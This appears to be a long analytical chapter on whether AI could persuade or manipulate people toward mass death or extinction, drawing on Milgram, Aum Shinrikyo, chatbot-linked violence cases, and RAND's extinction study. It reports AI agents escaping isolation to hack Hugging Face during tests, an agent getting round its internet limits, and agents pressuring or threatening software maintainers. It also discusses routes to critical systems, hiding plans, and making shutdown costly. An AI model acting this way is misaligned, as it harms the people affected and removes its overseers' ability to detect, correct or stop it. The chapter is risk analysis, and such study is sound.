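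*New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) describes another explanation for the obedience, "engaged followership", in which people do bad things willingly when they believe they are serving a noble cause, in this case science. It is hard to think of a cause that would make most people willing to help kill everyone, though many causes could justify a single step towards it. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* reviews several more explanations, including people's reluctance to defy an authority openly and their tendency to carry on with something they have started. Each shock Milgram's volunteers were asked to give was only slightly stronger than the last. An AI adviser could lead someone on by similarly small steps, but that person would usually have time to go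 home and talk to someone, which Milgram's volunteers did not.

### People who want everyone dead

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had what a persuader would seem to need for mass murder. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that an apocalyptic war was coming and decided to help bring it about. By the early 1990s he had roughly 10,000 followers in Japan and many more in Russia. Over a thousand had left their jobs and families to live in the group's communes, including graduates in science and medicine from good universities. Most estimates put the group's assets in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

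Aum spent years trying to make weapons that could kill huge numbers of people. Its biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone. Its nerve-gas attack on the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 killed eight people, and its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed about a dozen and injured thousands.

Asahara persuaded scientists and doctors to help murder strangers without the backing of a state, which suggests that education does not reliably protect people from this kind of persuasion. But he also told his followers that believers would survive the coming war, so even they had not agreed to extinction. Despite its followers, money and expertise, Aum killed far fewer people than it wanted to, mainly because it had more trouble making weapons work than finding people willing to use them. An AI system might have helped the group avoid some of its mistakes, so Aum's failure is weaker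 evidence about a similar group with better advice.

Some people want everyone dead. The philosopher Émile Torres calls them omnicidal agents and has tried to work out who would destroy humanity if they could do it by pressing a button. Torres's candidates include religious believers who think the world has to end before it can be saved, radical environmentalists who see humanity as a disease of the planet, people who think the world's suffering outweighs its good, and killers with a personal hatred of the whole species, such as some school shooters.

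Nobody knows how many such people there are. Many who say they hate humanity would never hurt anyone, and most mass murderers want to kill a particular group rather than everyone. If one person in ten million met Torres's description, there would be about 800 in the world. Premise 3 is right that this is a tiny fraction, but their rarity matters less to a system that talks to a large part of humanity. It would only have to find these people and put them in touch with each other, without needing to convert them.

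People who want humanity gone would probably be poor recruits. They are unlikely to hold many of the jobs that give access to dangerous machines or materials, and employers in those fields screen staff partly to keep such people out. They might not get along either, since an environmentalist wants the rest of nature to flourish, while someone who wants to end all suffering may want the animals gone too.

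### Chatbots and violence

Early on Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, climbed into the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of the previous three weeks talking to Sarai, an AI companion he had created on the Replika app. A court sentenced him to nine years, as Melley (2023) reported in *UK man encouraged by an AI chatbot to kill Queen Elizabeth II*.

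*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) gives the chatbot a smaller part than that headline suggests. Chail formed his plan in early 2021, mainly as revenge for a massacre by British troops at Amritsar in 1919. He applied for military and police jobs, some of them to get closer to the royal family, and bought the crossbow in November. He did not join Replika until 2 December. The judge found that the plan had not come from Chail's mental illness, though he accepted that Chail was psychotic by the time of the attack.

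Sarai did encourage Chail. When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, it said it didn't think so, and when he wondered about going after his target earlier than planned, it reassured him that this would be all right. One psychiatrist thought that being lonely and suicidal made him particularly vulnerable to this encouragement. But Sarai also told him that his purpose was to live. Chail later said he remembered this while hiding in the grounds and gave himself up because of it, and Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

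The same software seems to have both encouraged a would-be assassin and stopped him. It had no apparent plan and mostly responded warmly to whatever he told it. Under the control test, it falls far short of being the direct agent of the attack. The case is evidence that an agreeable chatbot can make a bad situation worse, but it is weaker evidence that a chatbot can turn someone into a killer.

In March 2026, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Jupiter, Florida, sued Google for wrongful death and over the design of its Gemini chatbot. The family claims that Gavalas treated a talking version of Gemini as his wife and came to believe it was a conscious being held captive in a warehouse near Miami's airport (Fortune, 2026). According to the lawsuit, he put on tactical gear and went there in late September 2025. The complaint alleges that Gemini convinced him he had been chosen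 to lead a war to free it and pushed him to stage a mass-casualty attack near the airport (quoted in the Miami Herald). The attack failed. He died by suicide in early October, and the lawsuit also blames Gemini for his death.

Google says that Gemini is designed not to encourage real-world violence or self-harm, but that "unfortunately AI models are not perfect". BroBible's *Father Of Florida Man Sues Google, Blames Gemini AI Chatbot* reports that the complaint also accuses Google of flagging the account 38 times for sensitive content without anyone reviewing the conversations, which Google disputes. These are one side's allegations, and plaintiffs naturally select the worst passages from a very long record.

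If the allegations are true, Gavalas differs from Chail in that the chatbot gave him the mission, and he accepted it because he falsely believed he was rescuing someone he loved. Nobody had to persuade him that mass murder was good, so his case would not count against the claim that few people would knowingly choose it. But it would suggest that a system could get someone to attempt an attack without their knowingly choosing mass murder.

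Two cases are too few to show how common this is. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, and about 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 840,000 and 1.8 million people. The estimates show how many vulnerable people a popular system talks to every week. They do not establish that ChatGPT caused any of this, and most people with psychosis never attack anyone.

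### Recruits, informers and secrets

Suppose a system with 1.2 billion users openly tried to recruit all of them for a plan to kill everyone. If it won over one in a million, it would have 1,200 recruits, about as many people as lived in Aum's communes. If one user in 10,000 reported the attempt, it would be reported 120,000 times, or 100 times for every recruit. These rates are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. At these rates, a system that approached its users in random order would be reported about 100 times before it gained its first recruit.

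The system would do better to be selective. Suppose it could identify the most receptive one per cent of its users, and that group included half of the potential recruits. If it approached only those 12 million people, it would gain 600 recruits and, at the same reporting rate, prompt 1,200 reports, or two per recruit. A chatbot that had read someone's messages for a year might be quite good at this selection. A report is only useful if somebody reads it and takes it seriously, so the disputed claim about the 38 flags matters.

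The recruits then have to keep the secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for the chance that somebody gives a conspiracy away:

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here L is the chance of exposure, N is the number of people involved, t is the time in years, and p is the chance that any one person exposes the plan in a given year. The chance that one person keeps quiet for a year is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one talks is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The rest of the formula treats this as a steady yearly rate and adds up the risk over t years.

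| Yearly chance that one person exposes the plan | Chance of exposure in five years, 12 people | Chance of exposure in five years, 1,200 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000004 | 0.02% | 2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.6% | 43% |
| 0.001 | 6% | 97% |

Grimes designed the model to test popular conspiracy theories. Schneier writes in *The Mathematics of Conspiracy* that it implies a faked Moon landing would have come to light within 3.7 years. Grimes also applied it to real secrets, including PRISM, an American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The lowest value in the table is close to the value at which the formula gives PRISM an even chance of exposure within six years, if 30,000 people knew about it.

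Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable and prone to failure". His formula supports this only if people are fairly likely to leak or if even a small chance of exposure counts as failure. At the lowest leak rate in the table, a conspiracy of 1,000 people would have about a 4 per cent chance of exposure in ten years, a risk most conspirators would accept.

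The model has drawn much criticism. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* endorses the complaint that a basic mathematical error makes the whole model inaccurate. The formula uses a probability as if it were a rate, so the chance of exposure in one year can never exceed 63 per cent, however many people know the secret and however likely each is to reveal it. This hardly matters here, because multiplying together everyone's yearly chance of keeping quiet gives 2 per cent and 99.8 per cent for the 1,200 recruits, instead of 2 per cent and 97 per cent.

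The model's assumptions are a bigger problem. It treats all conspirators as equally likely to talk and their decisions as independent. But a single arrest or quarrel can set off several confessions, and a frightened group may be quieter than its members would be on their own. Researchers also have to estimate p from exposed conspiracies, which probably makes conspirators seem more likely to talk than they are.

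In the table, a 250-fold increase in p moves the 1,200 recruits from almost certain secrecy to almost certain exposure. The formula doesn't determine p, which depends on what sort of people the recruits are. The staff who kept PRISM secret had passed security checks, faced prison if they talked, and mostly believed they were protecting their country. People who had agreed to kill everyone, including their own families, would have much stronger reasons to back out, and some of them would be very unstable. Chail told his chatbot about his plan and sent a video to about thirty people before he reached his target. For recruits like that, a p of 0.001 seems too low.

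On the other hand, recruits who each dealt only with the AI system would not know one another, so an informer could not name the others, whereas a member of an ordinary gang might. But the informer could still identify the system, and investigators who believed the story could search its records for other recruits or switch it off. Either would be harder if copies of the system were running on computers that nobody was watching.

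Exposure also does not guarantee that anyone acts in time. After the nerve-gas attack on Matsumoto, the police at first suspected a local man whose wife had been badly poisoned. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of nerve gas near one of Aum's compounds. The group still attacked the Tokyo subway eleven weeks later.

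## Hired helpers, deceived helpers and control of critical systems

An AI system could act through people who don't want humanity to go extinct. It might pay them for a task, lie to them about the task's purpose, or divide the work so finely that it hardly needs to lie. Helpers who don't know about the plan can't reveal it, whereas recruits who know what they have joined can. The system might also recruit no helpers and instead advise somebody who already has power.

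### Workers for hire

AI systems have already begun to hire people. RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026, lets software post a task, pick a worker and pay them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up by the platform's own count, and notes that no legal system recognises the AI doing the hiring as a person. The sign-up count doesn't show how many people have done any work through the site, and the commentary's own writer joined mostly out of curiosity.

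*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks visible on the site on 20 February. Ninety-nine had arrived through channels meant for software. People can use those channels too, so this doesn't prove that an AI system wrote the tasks, but some accounts behaved very much like machines. One posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. Several tasks involved telephoning a public library and sending the answers to an address where a program would collect them. Another involved finding a named person in San Francisco and approaching them.

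Mehta and Deshkumar also describe a post by an agent called Clawdia asking for an item to be delivered to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. They present it as a complete route from software to the physical world. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, quotes what seems to be the same post, in which the item was a cold Pepsi and the recipient was "my human David".

The typical task paid $25 per worker. The posts offered 12,049 places and attracted tens of thousands of applications, but the posters filled at most two or three percent of the places (the study's totals disagree). One of the researchers completed a task that involved following an Instagram page and sent in the proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. A system short of money could therefore get some labour by promising to pay, at least until workers learned to ignore such promises.

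To hire someone honestly, a system needs money, an account on a platform that will deal with it, and a task that somebody will do at the price offered. The money would usually come from a user who provides a payment card, though Krook also cites an Alibaba agent that began mining cryptocurrency unprompted during its training. Hiring could expose a plan mainly through payment records. The worker is less likely to expose it, because they may not know that an AI hired them. In RentAHuman's data, the poster was labelled as human for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that came through the software channels.

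Andon Labs, a start-up, has used a shop in San Francisco to test whether an AI system can manage people for months. It gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a payment card and instructions to make a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people. The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?* reports that some applicants did not realise they were talking to an AI, and that the founders signed the lease and helped with the permits. Fortune (2026) adds that the workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay.

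Luna could not keep a gift shop staffed, which is far easier than running a secret project through hundreds of strangers. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop had lost $62,000 after four months. Luna had posted an employee's salary in a public channel and granted every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. One employee said she had to "boss the boss" because it forgot things. Luna started out on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's most capable model, so a better one might do better.

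### Lies and divided work

Deceiving a helper costs less than honestly hiring one for dangerous work, but the helper has to believe the story until the job is done, and one call to the supposed client could expose the lie. GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker worked because the job was trivial and the worker had no reason to check. A request to carry something sealed into a guarded building would prompt more questions.

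An AI that divides a scheme among many workers can make lying to them almost unnecessary. Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has built an illegal pyramid scheme. The agent has hired one person to register a company, others to arrange finance and others to organise meetings. Each job is ordinary and legal on its own. The workers would mostly be innocent agents, except for any who suspected the truth and chose not to ask.

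Krook mainly worries that nobody might be criminally responsible for such a scheme. He proposes making both users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so that a prosecutor would not have to prove intent. This seems harsh on somebody earning $25, but a divided plan depends on workers not asking what their jobs are for, and strict liability would give them a reason to ask.

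Dividing up the work also weakens Timothy B. Lee's argument that the people carrying out a big project will discover what it is, but only if the parts look like normal business. Even then, the parts usually have to come together somewhere, and the people who work there see more than the others did. Lee's secret arms factory would have this problem however many contractors had supplied it.

Suppose a plan needs 20 separate jobs, and each worker has a 95 per cent chance of finishing without becoming suspicious enough to report it. If the chances are independent, all 20 jobs go unreported about 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, the figure is 82 per cent. The system can easily replace a worker who merely fails to turn up, but it cannot take back a report. But if a worker reports an odd parcel, somebody else still has to connect it with the other 19 jobs to uncover the plan.

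This is why *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that the filters on such marketplaces must check combinations of harmless-looking steps as well as single tasks. No platform can do that alone if the system spreads its jobs over several. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple screening rules flagged 52 of the 303 tasks with only one false alarm, but they wrote the rules after studying those same tasks. The rules also catch posts that look bad by themselves, such as a request to create accounts in bulk, and a well-divided plan might contain no such post.

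The sample included abuses such as fraud, impersonation and snooping, but no attempts to kill anyone. Krook's scenarios of AI masterminds are mostly hypothetical. The evidence from 2026 supports the modest claim that software can get strangers to do small physical tasks without telling them who wants the work done or why.

### Advice to people with power

An AI system that advises a decision-maker doesn't need to recruit helpers or have unwitting couriers deliver sealed parcels, because the decision-maker already commands money, staff or soldiers and only has to follow the advice. This could lead to disaster only if the decision-maker relies on the system for both facts and recommendations, or has stopped checking what it says. A second adviser with separate sources could expose false information, as could repeated failures of the system's predictions.

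The shop's first dismissal is a small example of Luna giving advice and people making the decision. Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and staff at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, described the dismissal as an early glimpse of what an AI boss might be like.

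The reviewers could presumably check this advice by counting late arrivals. It would be much harder to check a warning that a neighbouring country was about to attack, or that a trusted minister was leaking secrets. A human signs the decision either way, but the signature may add very little when the claim behind it is hard to check. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes measuring this directly by planting an error in what the system tells its supervisor and seeing whether the supervisor finds it, including when tired or overseeing several systems at once. The results would show far more about how well a safeguard works than the existence of a rule requiring a human to approve every action.

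People can also stop checking an AI system without being deceived. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) borrows the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active and passive loss of control. Loss of control is active when an AI system works to undermine human control, and passive when people stop overseeing the system in any meaningful way. A minister who approves every recommendation because the last 200 were good has lost control passively, even though the system still formally needs the minister's approval.

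### Three ways to gain a critical system

Premise 4 is that people can refuse to connect an AI system to a machine or can cut the connection. This covers only one of the ways a system could gain control of a power grid, a weapon or another machine capable of killing many people.

People may give an AI access to critical systems because they expect it to be useful. Barrett and colleagues list nuclear command, power grids and financial systems among the places where humans might deliberately install highly capable AI and later lose control of it. They use a safety engineering method for finding dangers in the connections between a system's parts. One lesson of this method is that disaster can happen even when every part, including the AI, works exactly as its makers intended. This requires no persuasion, although a persuasive AI might be better at talking its owners out of removing it.

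An AI system may also break into a machine without anyone agreeing to give it access. People still chose to put that machine on a network, as a sceptic could point out. But to refuse access in this case, they would have to keep every dangerous machine beyond the reach of every capable intruder, which is much harder than saying no when an AI system asks.

The AI may also persuade a gatekeeper, someone who can grant access to a critical system, to let it in. Persuading people can therefore lead to control of machines without a large following, and sometimes one person would be enough. Hacking can help the AI get that person's consent, because stolen messages may contain a secret it can use as blackmail.

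AI systems have pressured gatekeepers. Krook reports that in February 2026 an agent wrote and published "a personalized hit piece" about a programmer who had rejected its code. The programmer thought the agent was trying to shame him into accepting it. Krook also cites an experiment in which a system threatened to reveal a user's affair. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

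Maintainers decide which changes go into a program, and the changes they approve then run on other people's machines, including in systems the maintainers may never have heard of. But even if this maintainer had agreed, the agent would have been far from able to kill anyone. The program would have had to control something lethal, the change would have had to make it do something lethal, and everyone downstream would have had to miss the change. The refusal is evidence for the sceptic, but it is only one case, and it is less reassuring if a system could make the same request to a thousand maintainers.

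### The break-ins of 2026

The most serious incidents of July 2026 involved hacking rather than persuasion. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

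METR's interpretation is that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them. They were trying to get a good score on a hacking task that people had given them, and had not set out to hurt anyone. That is a reason not to treat the attack as a rehearsal for extinction.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that people had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, dates the earliest test to April and says that harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems. The routes overlap in this case because the models broke in themselves, but a human mistake had put real targets within their reach.

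Hugging Face stores models and data, and does not run weapons or power stations. To cause mass death from there, an agent would have to reach a machine that could kill, learn to operate it, defeat any physical safety devices on it, keep control while people tried to take it back, and have an objective that made all this worth doing. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each such step needs its own evidence, because evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. The July incidents are strong evidence for the first step, that AI agents can get into computers without permission, but hardly any evidence for the later ones.

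They do show that a large group of agents can work together without recruiting any humans. The earlier calculations about informers and leaks assumed human helpers. If a plan replaced most of those helpers with copies of the system, fewer people could expose it, but any physical task would still require humans or machines that no one has yet put under the system's control.

### How many chances to intervene?

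The sceptic can accept all this and answer that humanity will have several chances to prevent the catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. In their reconstruction, a superintelligence can threaten humanity only after people have built it, given up control over the resources it needs, automated the whole economy, given it access to weapons of mass destruction, and lost the ability to shut it down. On this argument, people can prevent the catastrophe because they can intervene at each of these points.

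Steven Pinker's advice not to build a doomsday computer concerns the first checkpoint, and Eric Schmidt's question about turning the computers off concerns the last. Richards and colleagues discuss most of the checkpoints in between and expect that "we will know in advance" when the risk is becoming credible.

The argument is strongest if the barriers fail independently. If five independent barriers each had a one-in-ten chance of failing, all five would fail together only once in 100,000 times. That figure would be much too low if the same thing could cause several barriers to fail. Most of these barriers consist of people noticing something and agreeing to act, so a system that could hide what it was doing, or persuade people that it was harmless, would weaken several of them at once.

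Swoboda and colleagues suggest several ways a superintelligence could get past the later checkpoints. It could earn money on financial markets, impersonate people, and obtain weapons by hacking. It could make itself so important to electricity and banking that shutting it down would do great damage, or keep copies elsewhere in case somebody tried. They are more hopeful about the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence, but it requires people to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then to cooperate, and both are difficult. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, and tools for looking inside a model can give a plausible but false account of it. In 2023, the signatories of an open letter asked AI companies to pause for six months, and none did.

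Much of the reply about later checkpoints follows from the definition of a superintelligence, so little of it applies to less capable systems. The July incidents provide some evidence about those systems. Richards and colleagues discussed weapons as something governments would have to build and hand over to an AI. The agents that entered Hugging Face's computers were not superintelligent, and nobody had given them access.

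Schmidt asked whether people wouldn't notice. In these cases they did, but not immediately. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI took until 20 July to find that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic's breaches went back to April, and the public learned of them at the end of July. A delay of days or months is tolerable when the damage is to a company's computers, but it might not be if the target were a power grid in winter.

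More awkwardly for the sceptic, all of these breaches happened during safety testing. Testing a model's hacking ability before release is supposed to be one of the checkpoints where people find out what they have built while they can still decide what to do about it, but in July the harm occurred during the test itself.

Later events favour the sceptic more. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted its external cybersecurity tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Both companies accepted these delays even though they compete directly, so the failure of the 2023 letter did not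 show that AI companies never stop.

But the pauses were short and came after the breaches, whereas the letter had asked for one beforehand. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had just placed at the highest danger level for hacking ability in its own framework. On 20 September an agent in one of its training runs got round the limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved a new model planned for October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

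People can intervene, and in 2026 they did so several times. Schmidt and Richards and colleagues deserve more credit on this point than their critics gave them. The critics were right that people are slow to notice problems and that competition soon pushes companies to move ahead again. OpenAI's success in stopping its agents is weak evidence for either side. If METR is right about the agents' goals, they were pursuing a test score rather than their own survival, so nobody has yet learned how hard it would be to stop a capable system determined to keep running.

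### The hard case of nuclear command

Nuclear command ought to be the best example of a working checkpoint, because the danger is obvious, governments control the weapons, and hardly anyone wants a machine to decide whether to use them. Richards and colleagues thought everyone could probably agree to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command.

Several nuclear-armed governments have said that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use them. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision. These are political statements that no inspectors check, but there is reason to believe them because leaders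 do not like giving away power.

The commitments are a good defence against an AI system being given the power to launch. They offer less protection against one that breaks into launch systems, because preventing that depends on security rather than policy. They offer almost no protection against one that influences the human who decides. If an AI system convinces a leader that missiles are on the way and the leader orders a strike, the decision is still under human control in the sense the commitments require.

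The safety-engineering method used by Barrett and colleagues shows this clearly because it examines both the controller and the information the controller acts on. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles had been launched. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more missiles. He could correct the machine because he had a reason for doubt that did not come from it. If one AI system had issued the warning, analyzed it and answered his question about the number of missiles, he would have had much less basis for doubting it.

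A persuader would also need to convince very few people. In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear strike. The officers who receive the order could refuse it, but they are trained to carry out valid orders and may have seen the same warning as the president. An AI system that failed to persuade 99 per cent of the people it talked to could still cause a nuclear strike if the president was among the other one per cent.

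Several studies have put language models into simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models run imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. None ever chose to give way or withdraw, even under severe pressure, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. These results are a good reason not to put language models in command.

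They are much weaker evidence about advice, because the models played against each other and no human had to be convinced. A president might read an aggressive recommendation and ignore it. What humans would have done in the same position also matters. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. They found broad agreement between the two groups, but significant differences in the particular actions they chose. The comparison shows that a model is not a reliable stand-in for an expert, but it does not show whether an expert would defer to a model.

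Horowitz and Kahn (2024) came closer to that question in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly too reluctant to trust it, people who knew a little more relied on it too much, and the over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. So AI advice can affect a military-type judgement, and a little familiarity with AI may make people more vulnerable to such advice. But the participants were members of the public, not military commanders, and no lives were at stake.

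An adequate study would give experienced officials a realistic crisis and an AI adviser that was sometimes badly wrong, then measure how often they noticed. Even that study would omit fear, exhaustion and the knowledge that the missiles might be real, all of which could make a leader either more cautious or more willing to believe the AI. Researchers also could not test the few people who actually hold the authority, whose susceptibility is what matters.

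## Why killing everyone is harder than killing many

Suppose an AI adviser convinced a president that missiles were on the way, and the war that followed destroyed most of the world's large cities. According to premise 5, even killing on that scale would fall short of extinction. In the 2023 Truthdig essay *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, the philosopher Émile Torres mentions a study in which a nuclear war between the United States and Russia left 3 billion people alive, more than a third of humanity.

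### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025, RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a detailed test of this premise. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team's starting hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They then looked for a counterexample by working through how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

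The team concluded that nuclear weapons would not be enough to kill everyone. Vermeer writes that even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team took persuasion seriously as a cause of war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, lists as one cause disinformation that convinces decision-makers a strike is necessary. But the researchers found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

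Disease was harder to dismiss. The study's team could not determine whether an engineered pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but did not rule it out. Vermeer goes slightly further in his article, calling it a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle for an attacker is that communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, and the attacker would then have to reach each one separately.

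The team's other scenario was malicious geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to cause harm. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles, even if AI sped it up. But some greenhouse gases are much stronger than carbon dioxide, and the researchers judged that releasing enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. They called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said AI's role was unclear.

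Vermeer concludes overall that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI but not completely out of the question. That supports a weaker claim than premise 5, which treats the gap between mass killing and extinction as impossible to close. The team also failed to confirm its hypothesis, even though the hypothesis was easy to defend, since a scenario could be quite likely to kill everyone without being "conclusively" a threat.

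Torres claimed that there was "no plausible account" of how an AGI, an AI with general abilities at least equal to a human's, could kill everyone. Torres was right to criticise the scenarios in question, which relied on self-replicating machines that nobody has built. But two years later, researchers who began as sceptics found two threats that they could not dismiss and that did not depend on such machines.

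In a reply called *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group focused on extinction risks, objected that the researchers gave no reason why a superintelligence would restrict itself to the three methods they had thought of. This is a fair objection to treating the study as proof that humanity is safe, but it isn't evidence that a fourth method exists. Torres had already answered this kind of argument by saying that if a superintelligence can do things beyond human understanding, anything might happen, including its failure to kill everyone.

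### One requirement out of four

Vermeer and his colleagues identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control of the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

They concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, so they consider persuasion necessary but not sufficient for extinction. Geoffrey Hinton's point that a machine can get people to pull levers is a good answer to the claim that an AI without a body can do nothing. It might also explain how an AI would gain control of physical systems, by persuading a gatekeeper to let it in. It does not explain how the AI would manage after those people were dead.

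An AI would have to aim at extinction to cause it. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an AI could cause a catastrophe without hostility or any intention to harm people. Both claims can be true, because people and machines can start a terrible war by accident, but it would be difficult for them to hunt down scattered survivors without meaning to.

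An AI whose only goal was to stop people interfering with it would have little reason to kill everyone, since a few hundred thousand survivors without electricity could hardly threaten it. It would need a goal that required every death, or one that used up the land and materials the survivors depended on. The people Torres was criticising worry about the second kind of goal, and expect a superintelligence to treat human bodies as raw material. Vermeer claims that extinction would have to be deliberate, but he accepts that somebody might unintentionally build an AI that met all four requirements, so a human would not have to want extinction for it to happen.

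The list may be too strict in requiring that the AI be able to survive without people. For geoengineering, The Sociable reports only three minimum requirements: organising large-scale chemical production, concealing it, and having extinction as an objective. Survival is probably left out because strong greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so they would keep heating the planet after the AI had stopped working.

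### The arithmetic of survivors

An event that killed 99.99 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave 820,000 alive. Vermeer thinks that a population of a few thousand could eventually revive the species, so 820,000 would be plenty if enough of them were near one another. If they were spread evenly over the world's land, each would have about 180 square kilometres. But survivors would often be close together, because whatever saved one person would tend to save the neighbours too.

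An event that killed 99.99 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave about 820,000 survivors. For the expected number of survivors to fall below one, each person's chance of living would have to be less than one in 8.2 billion, so the event would have to kill about 99.99999999 per cent of people. The additional deaths would equal only 0.01 per cent of the world's population, but the event would have to leave about one-millionth as many survivors.

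Several disasters might together achieve what one could not. Suppose three events each kill 99.99 per cent of the people still alive, and surviving one makes no difference to a person's chance of surviving the next. The expected number of survivors is then:

8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.0082

There would be less than one chance in a hundred that anybody was left.

The multiplication is correct, but the events would not be independent. People who survive a disaster that kills nearly everyone are not a random sample of humanity. Some live on remote islands or at polar research stations. Others are naturally resistant to a disease, or had enough warning to reach a shelter with food. Many of these advantages would also help in the next disaster. If just one per cent of those who survived the first event were beyond the reach of the other two, that one per cent would survive all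 three.

| Number of events | Expected survivors if the events are independent | Expected survivors if 1% of the first event's survivors are out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| One | 820,000 | 820,000 |
| Two | 82 | About 8,280 |
| Three | 0.0082 | About 8,200 |

The third event kills almost nobody in the last column, because nearly everyone it could reach is already dead. About 8,200 people remain, which is more than Vermeer's few thousand, although they might be too scattered to form a community. The one per cent is an invented figure, and the real one would depend on the disasters. Resistance to a disease doesn't protect people from hunger. Isolation protects them much better from infection than from a change in the global climate, which may be why the RAND team found geoengineering so hard to dismiss.

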